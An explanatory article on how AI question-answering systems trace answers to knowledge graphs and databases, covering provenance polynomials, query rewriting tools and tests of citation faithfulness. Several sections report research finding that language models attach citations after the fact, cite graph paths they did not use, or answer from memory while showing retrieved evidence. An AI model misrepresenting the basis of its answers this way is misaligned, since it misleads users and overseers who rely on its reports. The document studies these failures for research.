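# Tracing, checking and correcting AI answers drawn from knowledge graphs and databases

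## What does it mean to trace an answer, and which systems are compared?

Question-answering systems answer questions asked in ordinary language. Many now run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. A model can answer from what it learned in training, or the software around it can first look up information in documents, a database or a knowledge graph, which stores facts as statements linking one entity to another. Developers and researchers often say that answers from databases and knowledge graphs are easier to trace, check and correct than other AI answers. How true this is depends a good deal on what a system does with the data after finding it.

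The running example is the question "What is the nationality of the director of the film Kafr Kasem?" Answering it takes two facts: Borhane Alaouié directed the 1975 film, and he was Lebanese. The film itself is Syrian, so a system that confuses the film's country with the director's nationality will give a visibly wrong answer, "Syrian." The example comes from El Amrani and Galárraga's *GraphRAGProv* (2026), which presents a demonstration system that builds small knowledge graphs from text passages and queries them.

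### Tables, graphs and queries

A relational database keeps facts in tables. One table might list films, with columns for title, director and year ("Kafr Kasem", "Borhane Alaouié", "1975"), and another might list people with their nationalities. Someone has to choose the columns in advance, which can be awkward. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020), a long tutorial, gives the example of a tourist board that starts with a table of events, with columns for name, venue, type, start and end. Some events turn out to have several names or venues, and others have no end date yet, so the board keeps redesigning its tables until they hold little more than pairs of linked things, which is more or less a graph.

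Definitions of "knowledge graph" vary, and Hogan and colleagues adopt an inclusive one: a graph of data meant to "accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world", in which nodes represent entities and edges represent relations between them. A single edge, such as the one from Santiago to Chile with the label "capital of", makes a statement, also known as a triple because it has a subject, a relation and an object. The running example needs two of them:

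- (Kafr Kasem, director, Borhane Alaouié)
- (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese)

Large public graphs such as Wikidata, which volunteers maintain, hold enormous numbers of these. Most graphs give each entity its own identifier, so that two people with the same name are not confused with each other.

A query is an exact request in a formal language. SQL is the standard one for relational databases. For graphs in RDF, the web's standard format for such statements, it is SPARQL. Somewhat simplified, the SPARQL query for the example looks like this:

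```
SELECT ?nationality WHERE {
  KafrKasem   director      ?person .
  ?person     nationality   ?nationality .
}
```

The words with question marks are blanks. The database looks for every way to fill them so that both lines match stored statements, then returns whatever fills the blank after SELECT, which here is "Lebanese". In SQL, the same request would join the film table to the people table on the director's name.

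### Four kinds of answer

Suppose four systems all reply "Lebanese". What produced the word may be quite different in each.

In the simplest case, the model receives only the question, so its answer comes from its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) describes the existing methods for linking such an answer to particular training data as expensive and approximate, and notes that they produce nothing like a scholarly citation.

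Text-retrieval systems find passages that resemble the question in meaning and place them in the model's input, and the model reads them before writing the answer. This method is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents*, a 2026 survey, points out that classical RAG treats the passages as a flat collection, so for a two-step question the model may receive one passage about the film and another about Alaouié with no explicit mechanism for chaining them.

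Graph retrieval is meant to supply the chain. The software fetches statements or paths from a graph, and the model again writes the answer after reading them. Many such systems are called GraphRAG, which *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes as three steps: an AI model builds a network of concepts from documents, a retrieval step selects the relevant parts, and a language model combines those parts with the question to produce a response. In *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an influential variant, the model also steers the search. It starts from an entity in the question, scores the relations leading from it and follows the most promising ones. It repeats this until it rates the paths as sufficient, then writes an answer.

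An executed-query answer is the value that the database returns. A language model may well have written the query, as in *SPARQL-LLM* (2025), which describes a production system that turns ordinary questions into SPARQL and runs the queries against real knowledge graphs. But the database computes the value, so if the graph has no nationality for Alaouié, the result is empty. El Amrani and Galárraga use only this design, and their system does not fall back on text search or a model-written answer.

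The line between the last two kinds is the one that matters most here. Lan, He and colleagues (2021), in *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering*, call them "parse-then-execute" and "retrieve-and-generate". They credit the first with explicit evidence about the reasoning, and describe the reasoning step in the second as a black box that is harder to interpret. (Some of their retrieve-and-generate systems have a neural network rank the entities in the fetched part of the graph and return the top one. The answer is then always something in the graph, yet no query explains the choice.)

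Public claims about "graph-based" AI often obscure this distinction. Google's *Announcing the Data Commons Gemini CLI extension* promotes a tool for "directly querying" a knowledge graph of public statistics to "ground LLM responses". A database runs the query, but a model writes the response, and a reader could easily assume that the response is as reliable as the query. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) offers a vector database for Wikidata as a way to make language models more transparent and reliable. A vector database finds entries that are close in meaning to the question, but it does not work out an answer from them.

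Many systems also mix the kinds. KAG, for example, builds its graph from documents and turns to text retrieval when graph reasoning yields no results. According to figures that El Amrani and Galárraga cite, it answered from retrieved parts of the graph in only 33%, 34% and 18% of cases on three benchmarks. Even a system that executes queries may pass the result to a model for phrasing. A reader can still check the word "Lebanese" against the query result, but the rest of the sentence comes from the model.

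### Provenance, attribution, faithfulness, auditability

Provenance is the record of where an answer came from and how a system produced it. W3C's *PROV DM*, a web standard, defines it broadly as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a thing. A narrower and more useful notion for databases is the derivation, which is the set of stored facts that together yield a result and the way the query combined them. A database can compute the derivation alongside the result. Neither record establishes that the facts themselves are true, a point *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) makes about the W3C model.

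Attribution means naming the source that supports a claim, as a citation does. Graph facts are hard to attribute. Silvello observes that a statement such as (Aspirin, treats, Headache) has no author or title to cite, and "according to Wikidata" lumps together millions of independent assertions.

A citation can also be accurate but misleading. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that supports this. The model may have used the document, or it may have answered from its weights and attached a document that agreed. The output is the same either way. They therefore count a citation as faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The last condition is the most demanding because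 nobody can verify it by reading the document.

They call attaching a citation after the fact "post-rationalization", and in their experiment it accounted for up to 57% of citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added a control to the existing method and found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. Both results suggest the problem is real, but its size is uncertain. Both concern citations to text, though the same problem could in principle affect graph paths. A graph-retrieval system could display both Kafr Kasem statements and still have taken "Lebanese" from its weights.

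Auditability is how far an outsider can reconstruct and test an answer from the records of the whole system that produced it. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, a paper about AI agents that produce research reports, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that a log of actions is not enough, because it lists the searches an agent made and the code it ran but not which source supports which claim. They propose measuring how many claims have a trace, whether the traced source supports the claim, whether conflicting evidence stays visible, and how much effort an audit takes. Effort matters because a trace is useless if nobody has time to follow it.

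### The chain from question to source

For an executed-query answer, a full trace runs through six links, and each can fail in its own way.

| Link | In the example | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The nationality of the director of *Kafr Kasem* | The wording is ambiguous: the film shares its name with a town |
| Query | Film to director, then director to nationality | It asks for something else, such as the film's country |
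| Result | "Lebanese" | It is empty or incomplete, or a model garbles it in the retelling |
| Derivation | The two statements, in combination | The system keeps no record of it, or an incomplete one |
| Stored statement | (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese) | It is false or out of date, or the graph has the same person under two identifiers |
| Original source | A sentence calling Alaouié a Lebanese film director | It does not support the statement, or is itself wrong |

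These failures occur in practice, sometimes even when the answer is correct. El Amrani and Galárraga ran 400 questions from two benchmarks through their system. One asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from. The system correctly returned India, but the word "Indian" in the source passage describes the film. This is the same confusion as in the Kafr Kasem example, but here the answer doesn't reveal it because the film and its director share a country. Another question asked when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating. The query returned the correct year, 1986, from two statements that each had support in the text, but it didn't establish that the company in question had published the game. In a third case, the query found nothing because the graph used one identifier for a man's father and another for the same father's date of birth. An empty result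 has no derivation, so someone had to inspect the graph and the query directly to find the fault.

The system returned an answer to 327 of the 400 questions, and 311 of those answers had a complete trace back to exact words in a source. The setting was favourable because the model that built the graphs and wrote the queries had access to the expected answers, and the system started from the right passages. The results show that a complete trace is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often one would exist in ordinary use.

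### Tracing, checking and correcting

"Easier to trace, check and correct" covers three separate tests, and a system can pass one and fail another. Tracing an answer means getting from it back to the statements and sources behind it. The *Labyrinth* answer is easy to trace.

An answer can be checked if someone can then establish that every link holds, and *Labyrinth* fails this test. Nasir and colleagues checked their results more successfully. They used a knowledge graph to screen English healthcare providers against a waiting-time threshold of 92%, then recomputed the outcome separately from the official source data. The two results agreed for all 532 providers with data, of which 91 met the threshold and 441 did not. One more provider had no figures, and the system left it as unavailable instead of counting it as zero. This confirms that the graph and the query reproduce the published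 numbers, but not that the providers reported the right numbers.

An answer is correctable if someone can repair the fault behind it and the repair changes the answer. In an example from Sun and colleagues, their system was asked for the spring training stadium of the baseball team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic, and it replied "Bright House Field". The path it displayed led to a statement with an outdated stadium name, and once that statement was corrected, the system could answer properly. The example shows the appeal of correction well, but it is a single case, and someone had to suspect the answer before anyone looked at the path.

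### The claim and the main doubt

The claim is that structured data makes all three tests easier to pass than retrieved text or a model's weights do. Sun and colleagues describe this as "knowledge traceability" and "knowledge correctability". They argue that the reasoning paths are explicit and editable, so people can find the faulty fact and change it there without retraining a model.

The main doubt is that the answer may not have come from the visible path. In a small experiment on questions that need several steps, TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026), in *TRIAGE*, found that a capable model could still answer from its weights when graph retrieval had missed the evidence. A failed lookup then looks the same as a successful one, so they recommend scoring the retrieval before looking at the answer. Think-on-Graph does this by design: if its search reaches the maximum depth without enough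 information, the model answers entirely from its weights. In one of its showcase examples, about Australia's majority party, the graph supplies the prime minister's name but the model supplies the party from its weights, so correcting the graph would not fix an error in the party.

Executed queries avoid this problem because the value has to come from the database. But the query itself may be wrong. In most current systems a language model writes the query, which may run without error yet return the film's country when the user wanted something else.

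## What can a database record about how an answer was computed?

When a database runs a query, it can record which stored facts it matched and how it combined them. This record is especially useful when the query is wrong. If a model misreads the Kafr Kasem question and its query returns "Syrian", the record will contain one statement about the film's country and nothing about the director. Ordinary databases return the result and discard this information, so someone has to add the record-keeping, and researchers have proposed several answers to what the record should contain.

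### Where, why and how

The running example needs a small extension. Suppose the graph comes from text, and two passages both mention the director's nationality. The graph then holds three entries:

- a: (Kafr Kasem, director, Borhane Alaouié)
- b: (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese), from one passage
- c: (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese), from another passage

Entries b and c make the same statement, but they have separate identifiers so that each keeps its own source.

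In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished between where a result such as "Lebanese" comes from and why it is an answer. Where-provenance is the location in the source data from which the query extracted the value, which here is the last position in entries b and c. It leaves out entry a, even though the query would have found nothing without it. Where-provenance helps trace a misspelt name to its source cell, but it doesn't explain why the value counts as an answer.

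Why-provenance covers the source data that had some influence on whether a result appears. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in their survey *Provenance in Databases*, explain it through "witnesses". A witness is a set of stored facts that is enough to produce the result. The answer "Lebanese" has two, {a, b} and {a, c}. An older notion, lineage, pools all the contributing facts into one set, {a, b, c}, which doesn't show that the answer depends on a but needs only one of b and c.

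How-provenance also records how the query combined the facts. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) proposed the term in a footnote in *Provenance Semirings*. In their example, the query can derive two results by combining the same two table rows, r and s, but it can also derive the first from r alone and the second from s alone. If r turns out to be unreliable, only the second result can be derived without it. A pooled set of rows hides this difference because it is the same for both results. (Confusingly, the paper calls the pooled set "why-provenance".) Witnesses would be enough to tell the two results apart, but how-provenance retains more, such as whether a derivation used the same fact twice.

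All these records describe the query as written. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries can return identical results on every possible database and still have different provenance. If one query copies a travel agency's name from a table of agencies and another copies the same name from a table of tours, the where-provenance differs. A redundant condition in a query can also add redundant facts to the why- and how-provenance, although the smallest witnesses stay the same. So when a model writes the queries, the same question asked twice could produce the same answer with different-looking derivations, and the difference would not be a sign of error.

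### Calculating with derivations

For the Kafr Kasem question, how-provenance holds little that the two witnesses don't. Its main advantage is that people can calculate with it.

Green and colleagues noticed that database researchers were using very similar calculations for different purposes, including counting duplicate rows, handling rows that may or may not exist, and computing probabilities. In each case, every row carries a tag, and the query combines the tags as it combines the rows. The tags come from a commutative semiring, which is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the rules of school arithmetic: the order of the terms doesn't matter, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. A semiring doesn't need subtraction or division. The whole numbers from 0 upwards form a semiring,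 and so do the values true and false, with "or" as the addition and "and" as the multiplication.

In provenance, multiplication marks facts that the query used together, and addition marks alternative derivations of the same result. If each entry's tag is simply its own letter, "Lebanese" ends up with a polynomial:

```
a·b + a·c
```

The polynomial a·b + a·c records both ways the query can derive the answer, by using a with b or a with c. Replacing b with 0 shows what would happen if someone deleted b. The polynomial becomes a·c, so the query can still derive the answer from a and c. Replacing a with 0 makes the whole polynomial 0, so deleting a removes the answer. Replacing every letter with 1 gives 1 + 1 = 2, the number of derivations.

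Green and colleagues proved that, for any query built from selecting, joining and merging data, computing the polynomial first and substituting the values later gives the same result as running the query on those values from the start. A database can therefore compute the polynomial once and reuse it for purposes nobody anticipated, such as finding the answers that depend on a fact someone has since corrected.

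Probabilities need more care. Suppose software extracted the three entries from text with confidences of 0.95 for a, 0.9 for b and 0.8 for c, and suppose that extraction errors are independent. The answer has support if a is right and at least one of b and c is right:

```
0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931
```

It is tempting to work out the two derivations separately and then combine them:

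```
a·b: 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855
a·c: 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76
1 − (1 − 0.855) × (1 − 0.76) = 0.965
```

This is wrong because both derivations use a. The second calculation treats them as independent, as if a could fail in one and hold in the other, so the answer looks more certain than it is. *SPARQLcirc* (Wu, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same mistake on a graph of drug interactions. Two chains of interactions lead from aspirin to omeprazole and share their last link. Treating the chains as independent gives 0.831 instead of the correct 0.774.

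With three facts the fix is easy, since one can factor out *a* by hand, but in general it is hard. Wu and colleagues note that the exact calculation is #P-hard even for some fixed, simple query patterns, so the time it takes can increase very rapidly as the graph grows. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the facts are independent. If the second passage is a copy of the first, *b* and *c* will tend to be wrong together, and 0.98 is too high. The polynomial would not show this, because the copying happened before the facts reached the database.

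### Getting a database to keep the record

*ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes an extension to PostgreSQL, a widely used relational database. ProvSQL gives each row of a table an identifier and rewrites incoming queries so that they combine identifiers along with the data. It stores the resulting expressions as a circuit, a network in which parts shared by several results appear only once. If a query uses features ProvSQL can't handle, it stops with an error message rather than produce a doubtful derivation.

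*Native Provenance Computation for Federated and Non-Federated SPARQL Queries* (Asma, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) presents NPCS, a method for knowledge graphs that turns a SPARQL query into a longer one that returns the polynomial with each result. In one example, a query looks for London either as the capital of the UK or as a city in the UK. The first route uses one statement (u1) and the second uses two (u2 and u3), so the result carries u1 ⊕ (u2 ⊗ u3), where ⊕ and ⊗ are the semiring's addition and multiplication. NPCS requires no change to the database software, but it needs an identifier for every statement (called reification), and many graphs don't have these.

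Estimates of how much tracking slows queries vary widely. Sen and colleagues tested ProvSQL on databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes and found that tracking made queries take around two to three times as long overall, a ratio that stayed roughly constant as the data grew. One query showed no slowdown at 8 gigabytes because the rewriting led PostgreSQL to choose a faster plan. Another, which computed eight totals and similar summaries over the largest table, ran out of memory on databases larger than 2 gigabytes. Where-provenance is off by default because it adds further overhead, according to ProvSQL's *where provenance* manual page.

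Asma and colleagues put the overhead of NPCS at around 10%. Wu and colleagues point out that NPCS writes a separate expression for every answer, repeating any part that several answers share, whereas ProvSQL's circuit stores that part once. *Data Flow Control* (2026), a paper about enforcing safety policies on AI agents that handle data, found the overhead of capturing provenance prohibitive even for simple queries.

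These figures are hard to compare because the databases, queries and baselines all differ. Even a threefold slowdown would probably go unnoticed for a question like the Kafr Kasem one, which touches a handful of statements, but it would matter a lot for a service that runs heavy analytical queries all day.

The tracking software can also fail. Nasir and colleagues tested the published version of NPCS, unmodified, while screening English healthcare providers. On 1,044 observations, every polynomial contained exactly the four expected facts, and on a larger pattern all 12 polynomials contained the expected 15. But when they included a numerical condition in the query, the rewritten query returned no rows, so they had to apply the condition afterwards. A failure like this is easy to misread because a query also returns no rows when the graph has no matching facts.

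### Totals, negation and missing answers

The algebra works best for queries that look up and join facts, but many real questions ask for a total, an average or the things that lack some property.

Take a total first. If a query adds up two salaries, 10 from row t1 and 20 from row t2, a polynomial over t1 and t2 shows which rows contributed to there being a total, but it doesn't contain the amounts. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) illustrates this gap with a small worked table. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, supplied the standard remedy, which ProvSQL also uses. It attaches each row's tag to the value that the row contributes and leaves the sum unfinished:

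```
10∗t1 + 20∗t2
```

Deleting the second row now correctly changes the total to 10. The remedy works for functions like sums, counts and minimums, where one can combine the results for two groups into the result for both. The average of two groups' averages is generally not the average of all their members, so for averages a system has to track the sum and the count separately and divide at the end.

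Provenance is harder to define when a query uses one summary inside another, for example to find the departments whose average salary is above the company's average. Sen and colleagues say there is currently no clear account of what the provenance of such a query should be for semirings in general. This rules out many ordinary business reports. Only six of the 22 query templates in TPC-H, a standard benchmark for decision-support databases, ran with provenance in ProvSQL without changes, and none did in the two other systems Sen and colleagues tested. For graphs, *Computing How-Provenance for SPARQL Queries via Query Rewriting* (Hernández, Galárraga and Hose, 2021), the forerunner of NPCS, leaves out aggregate functions.

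A correct derivation of a total or an average may not help a reader much. An average over a million rows depends on every row, so its derivation has a million entries, and a reader who wants to check the figure is better off recomputing it.

Negation is awkward for a different reason, which is that adding a fact can remove an answer. If a query asks for directors with no recorded nationality, adding a director's nationality removes that director from the results. This never happens with simple lookups. *Provenance Circuits for Trees and Treelike Instances* (Amarilli, Bourhis and Senellart, 2015) points out that semiring provenance handles negation poorly, and that its standard definition covers only monotone queries, in which extra facts never remove an answer. Later work added a limited kind of subtraction, called monus. With it, Alaouié's entry in the query about missing nationalities becomes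 a ⊖ (b ⊕ c), which can be read as "a, and neither b nor c". The expression is currently false, so the query doesn't list him. He would appear if someone deleted both b and c. ProvSQL and NPCS each support a version of this operation.

An empty result is the hardest case to explain because it has no polynomial to inspect, although this may be when a user most wants an explanation. Research on "why-not" provenance tries to explain empty results by looking for derivations that would have succeeded if some missing fact had been present. *PUG* (2018) presents a system that handles both why and why-not questions. Why-not questions are difficult because any database lacks a great many facts, most of them because they are false. If a query finds no nationality for a director, a why-not explanation can identify the gap, but it can't establish whether the nationality is unknown, absent from this graph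 or stored under another name.

### From the derivation back to the text

A provenance polynomial traces an answer back only to stored statements. When software has built the graph from documents, a reader also needs to trace each statement to the text it came from. El Amrani and Galárraga built a demonstration system, GraphRAGProv, to connect these two steps.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first reads each passage and writes statements, and it must quote the words that support each statement's subject, relation and object. A program that uses no model then searches the passage for these quotations and records their exact character positions. If it can't find a quotation, it sends the model a correction request, and a quotation that still can't be found doesn't count as exact evidence. Each statement gets its own identifier, even when another passage yields the same triple. When a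 question comes in, the model writes a SPARQL query, NPCS rewrites it, and the graph database returns the answer with its polynomial. A user can click on any factor in the polynomial to see the supporting words highlighted in the passage.

With a single source for Alaouié's nationality, the Kafr Kasem answer carries the polynomial id1 ⊗ id2. The second identifier leads to the sentence "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director". The word "nationality" doesn't occur there, so the model inferred the relation from "is a" and "Lebanese". The inference is right here, but the program that locates quotations can't check it, because it only checks that the words are in the passage.

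The overall figure of 311 complete traces from 400 questions hides a large difference between the two benchmarks that supplied the questions.

| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 |
| Query ran | 200 | 198 |
| Query returned an answer | 193 | 134 |
| Complete trace to the text | 193 | 118 |

On the first benchmark, every answer came with a complete trace. On MuSiQue, 66 questions, a third of the total, got no answer, and another 16 got one whose provenance the system couldn't decode. El Amrani and Galárraga kept the first query that ran, whether or not its answer was correct, but that is still a lot of unanswered questions. The system started from the right passages, and its model had access to the expected answers while building the graph and writing the query.

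A trace counts as "complete" here if every identifier in the polynomial leads to a statement and every statement leads to matching words in a passage. All 311 traces were complete, including two that the first section described as faulty. In the *Meesaya Murukku* case, where "Indian" described the film and not its director, the query and the derivation are both fine, and anyone who clicks through to the sentence can see the misreading.

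In the *Labyrinth* case, both statements in the derivation have good support, and the polynomial accurately records what the query did. The derivation is flawed because no statement connects the game to Acornsoft, the company in question. A reader can notice the missing connection because the derivation is short and lists everything the query used, but one who only checks whether each statement is true will approve the derivation.

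In the Aldobrandino case, the graph listed one father under two identifiers, and the query found nothing. A why-not explanation might have shown that the first identifier had no date of birth, but someone would still have had to discover that the second identifier referred to the same man.

The trace can also show that a question needed less evidence than people thought. According to the benchmark's annotations, one question about the Caledon River required two passages, but both statements needed for the derivation came from one passage.

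El Amrani and Galárraga present these as representative cases and don't count how many of the 311 traces rest on a misread sentence or a query that doesn't address the question. The experiment shows that derivations help people locate faults once they look, but without that count it doesn't show how often faults occur.

### When the query calls a language model

Everything so far assumes that the database carries out each step itself, but some data warehouses now offer SQL functions that apply a language model to a column of text. A single query might select last year's police reports by date and have a model extract the officers' names from each one.

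The database can still record which row went into the model and which value came back. It can't record how the model got from one to the other, because it has no access to the model's internal computation. If the row contains a 35-page document, the database can trace the value exactly only as far as that document, so anyone checking the value has 35 pages to read. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, encountered this problem in a project with journalists on police use-of-force records, which covers more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages.

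A model can be asked to name the sentences it used. Lin and colleagues tested this on five sets of documents by checking whether the named sentences were enough to produce the same answer again. This succeeded in only 65% of cases for gpt-4o-mini, 74% for gpt-4o and 53% for gemini-2-flash. All three models are old and newer ones may well do better, but their lists would need the same check. Selecting the 10% of the text most similar to the question did no better, with success rates between 49% and 78% depending on the documents.

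They propose a definition that includes its own check: a "verifiable provenance" is a part of the text from which the same model gives the same or an equivalent answer to the same question. The whole document trivially qualifies, so they also want the provenance to be minimal, meaning that removing any one sentence changes the answer.

Their system, BLIP, searches for such a part in two stages. In the first, it divides the text into blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and the answer. It then either adds blocks from the top of the ranking until the answer reappears, or starts with all the blocks and repeatedly discards the less relevant half as long as the answer stays the same. In the second, it tries deleting the remaining sentences, singly or in growing batches, and keeps each deletion that leaves the answer unchanged. BLIP's cost is comparable to the original query's. Deleting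 sentences one by one from the full text would also work, but on one set of documents this took over two hours per question and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the question.

By construction, what BLIP returns always reproduces the answer. This is a weaker guarantee than it may sound, for several reasons:

- If the model's answer is wrong, BLIP will find text that reproduces the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues are explicit that no provenance can be correct in that case.
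- The text may yield the right answer by accident. In their example, the question is when a scientific paper came out, and one of the passages that reproduces the year is a reference to a different paper from the same year.
- When two answers differ in wording, a language model judges whether they are equivalent. In their tests such judges were right about 94% of the time.
- As with derivations in databases, averages and negation cause trouble. Asked for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a model gives 3, and the single number 3 is then a minimal provenance for the answer.

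The guarantee also doesn't make the passage a faithful explanation, because a model with the answer stored in its weights might give the same answer with almost any passage, even an irrelevant one. A database derivation avoids this problem because it records the computation as it happens, whereas BLIP has to reconstruct the computation afterwards from the outside.

Lin and colleagues recommend SQL over their own method for questions that depend on a logical condition, such as finding the rows where a value equals 4. A model can write the query and the database can run it, and exact provenance tracking already works for such queries.

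## Does a cited graph path show what the model relied on?

A database can record how it derived an answer because it combines the facts itself. In graph retrieval, a language model combines them, so the software can display the path it fetched but has no record of how much of that path the model used. Papers about these systems often call the answers "faithful", usually in a much weaker sense than the causal one Wallat and colleagues use.

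### Two systems that display their paths

Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, describe a system known as RoG, which works in three steps:

1. A language model, fine-tuned on the graph, reads the question and proposes up to three plans. A plan is a sequence of relations with no entities filled in. For the Kafr Kasem question, a good plan is "director, then nationality".
2. A search program starts from the entity in the question and collects every path in the graph that follows a plan. Here it finds one, from Kafr Kasem through Borhane Alaouié to Lebanese.
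3. The model reads all the fetched paths and writes an answer, with an explanation that cites the path it favours.

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has the model write the path itself but prevents it from writing one that isn't in the graph. The software first collects all paths of up to two steps from the question's entities and stores them as text in a prefix tree, which lists the ways each partial path can continue. A language model produces text piece by piece, giving each possible next piece a probability. While the model is writing a path, the software sets the probability to zero for any piece that would depart from every stored path. After "Kafr Kasem, director", the model can continue only with "Borhane Alaouié" (or another director, if the graph lists one).

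Once the path is finished, the model writes a tentative answer without the restriction. The system produces ten paths this way, each with a tentative answer, and a second, more general model reads them all and writes the final answer.

RoG guarantees that the paths its search program fetched exist in the graph, but the explanation is the model's own text and could still misquote them. Graph-constrained reasoning guarantees that the paths its first model wrote exist in the graph. Neither system restricts the answer, and neither checks that a path answers the question or led the model to its answer. Luo, Zhao and colleagues define reasoning as faithful if the path can be found in the graph, so their 100% score for faithfulness follows from the design.

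The accuracy scores were among the best of their time, but they are now mainly of historical interest because the language models involved are several generations old. RoG's top answer was correct for 85.7% of questions on WebQSP, a benchmark of fairly simple questions, and for 62.6% on the harder CWQ. Graph-constrained reasoning later reached 92.6% and 75.8%, though its slightly more lenient measure accepts a correct answer anywhere in the output.

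### Why a real path can be the wrong one

RoG's experiments suggest that existing paths often fail to answer the question. Luo, Li and colleagues left out the third step, in which the model chooses among the fetched paths, and returned whatever stood at the end of each one. On WebQSP, 47% of the returned answers were correct, and on CWQ, 19%. With the third step included, these figures rose to 75% and 58%. So the model filters out many wrong answers, and the paths don't show how it does this.

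One of their example questions is which stadium was home to the team that won the 1946 World Series. The search fetched two paths with the same relations, both leading from the series to the St. Louis Cardinals and from there to a stadium. One ended at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium, the team's spring training ground. The model picked Busch Stadium, the expected answer, and cited its path. But nothing in the two paths favours one stadium over the other, so the model probably relied on what it had learned in training. A reader who sees only the cited path won't know that the graph supported a different answer equally well.

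The training method may add to the problem. Both systems learn from the shortest paths between the entity in a question and the known answer, whether or not those paths express what the question asks. For example, the film *Meesaya Murukku* and its director are both from India. If a graph records the film's country, the shortest path from the film to India bypasses the director. A model trained on such examples could learn to look up a film's country when asked for its director's country.

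A showcase example from graph-constrained reasoning is similar. Asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, the system goes from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to his other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct and the path exists in the graph, but it only shows that the two have a child together. The same route would give a wrong answer for anyone who had a child with someone other than their spouse.

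It's also possible for the answer not to depend on the path at all. Luo, Zhao and colleagues switched off the restriction and let the model write any path it liked. On CWQ, accuracy hardly changed, but among the correct answers only 48.1% now came with a path that existed in the graph. In one case the model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is correct. The answer can't have come from that path. With the restriction on, the path ends at Mobile and agrees with the answer, but this doesn't establish that the model has started using it. (On WebQSP, accuracy fell as well when they removed the restriction, so there the real paths do seem to have helped.)

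### Answers partly from memory

Some systems use the model's own knowledge on purpose. *Paths-over-Graph* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) searches for paths that connect all the entities in a question and asks the model whether these are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the model guesses possible answers from memory and the software looks for paths that include them. If that fails too, the software searches neighbouring entities. As a last resort, the model combines whatever paths were found with its own knowledge.

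Tan and colleagues then looked at where the correct answers came from. In up to 14% of cases, depending on the dataset and the version of the system, the paths were incomplete and the model filled in the rest from memory. In up to 9%, the model guessed first and then found support in the graph. Such a path may still be good evidence for the answer, even though the model found it after guessing.

These percentages show which stage of the procedure produced the answer, and they probably understate the role of memory. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could have produced from memory many of the answers that Tan and colleagues attribute to the graph alone. Tan and colleagues also compared the relations in the system's paths with those in the reference query for each question. Even on WebQSP, the dataset with the closest match, the paths contained all the reference relations for only about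 60% of the correctly answered questions. Tan and colleagues regard the remaining paths as novel routes to the answer. Some no doubt are, but others could resemble the Ferguson path, and the comparison doesn't show which.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, distinguish three properties of an answer from an agent, a model that searches a graph over several turns. An answer is *correct* if it matches the expected one, *reached* if the expected answer appears in what the agent retrieved, and *supported* if the right query, run on the retrieved statements alone, would return it. Suppose an agent answers the Kafr Kasem question after retrieving only the statement that Alaouié was Lebanese. Its answer is correct and reached, but not supported, because nothing retrieved connects him to the film.

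A correct answer is weak evidence that an agent needed the graph. On WikiWebQuestions, a benchmark of Wikidata questions, the small model GPT-4o-mini got 68% right without a graph, while an agent trained to search the graph got 73%. On GTSQA, a harder benchmark, the model got 16% and the agent 48%, so the graph contributed far more there.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues argue that agents skip evidence partly because their training rewards only the answer. They built training questions backwards from the graph, so they knew the supporting statements for each question in advance, and rewarded the agent the first time it retrieved each statement. This reward raised the share of supporting statements retrieved from 73% to 78% on WikiWebQuestions and from 51% to 59% on GTSQA. Accuracy also rose by about three percentage points on each benchmark. Even with the reward, the agent missed about two-fifths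 of the evidence on GTSQA. The method also measures only retrieval, and an agent could retrieve every supporting statement and still answer from memory.

### Testing a citation by changing the graph

To find out whether a citation mattered, one can change the graph and ask again. There are three things to test:

- A citation is **necessary** if the answer changes when someone removes the cited facts.
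- It is **sufficient** if the answer survives when only the cited facts remain.
- It is **complete** if nothing uncited mattered, so that removing the other facts the system looked at makes no difference.

The results of these tests are easy to misread. If two entries both record that Alaouié was Lebanese, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model relied on the one that was removed. As with BLIP's passages, any citation will seem sufficient if the model can already produce the answer without it.

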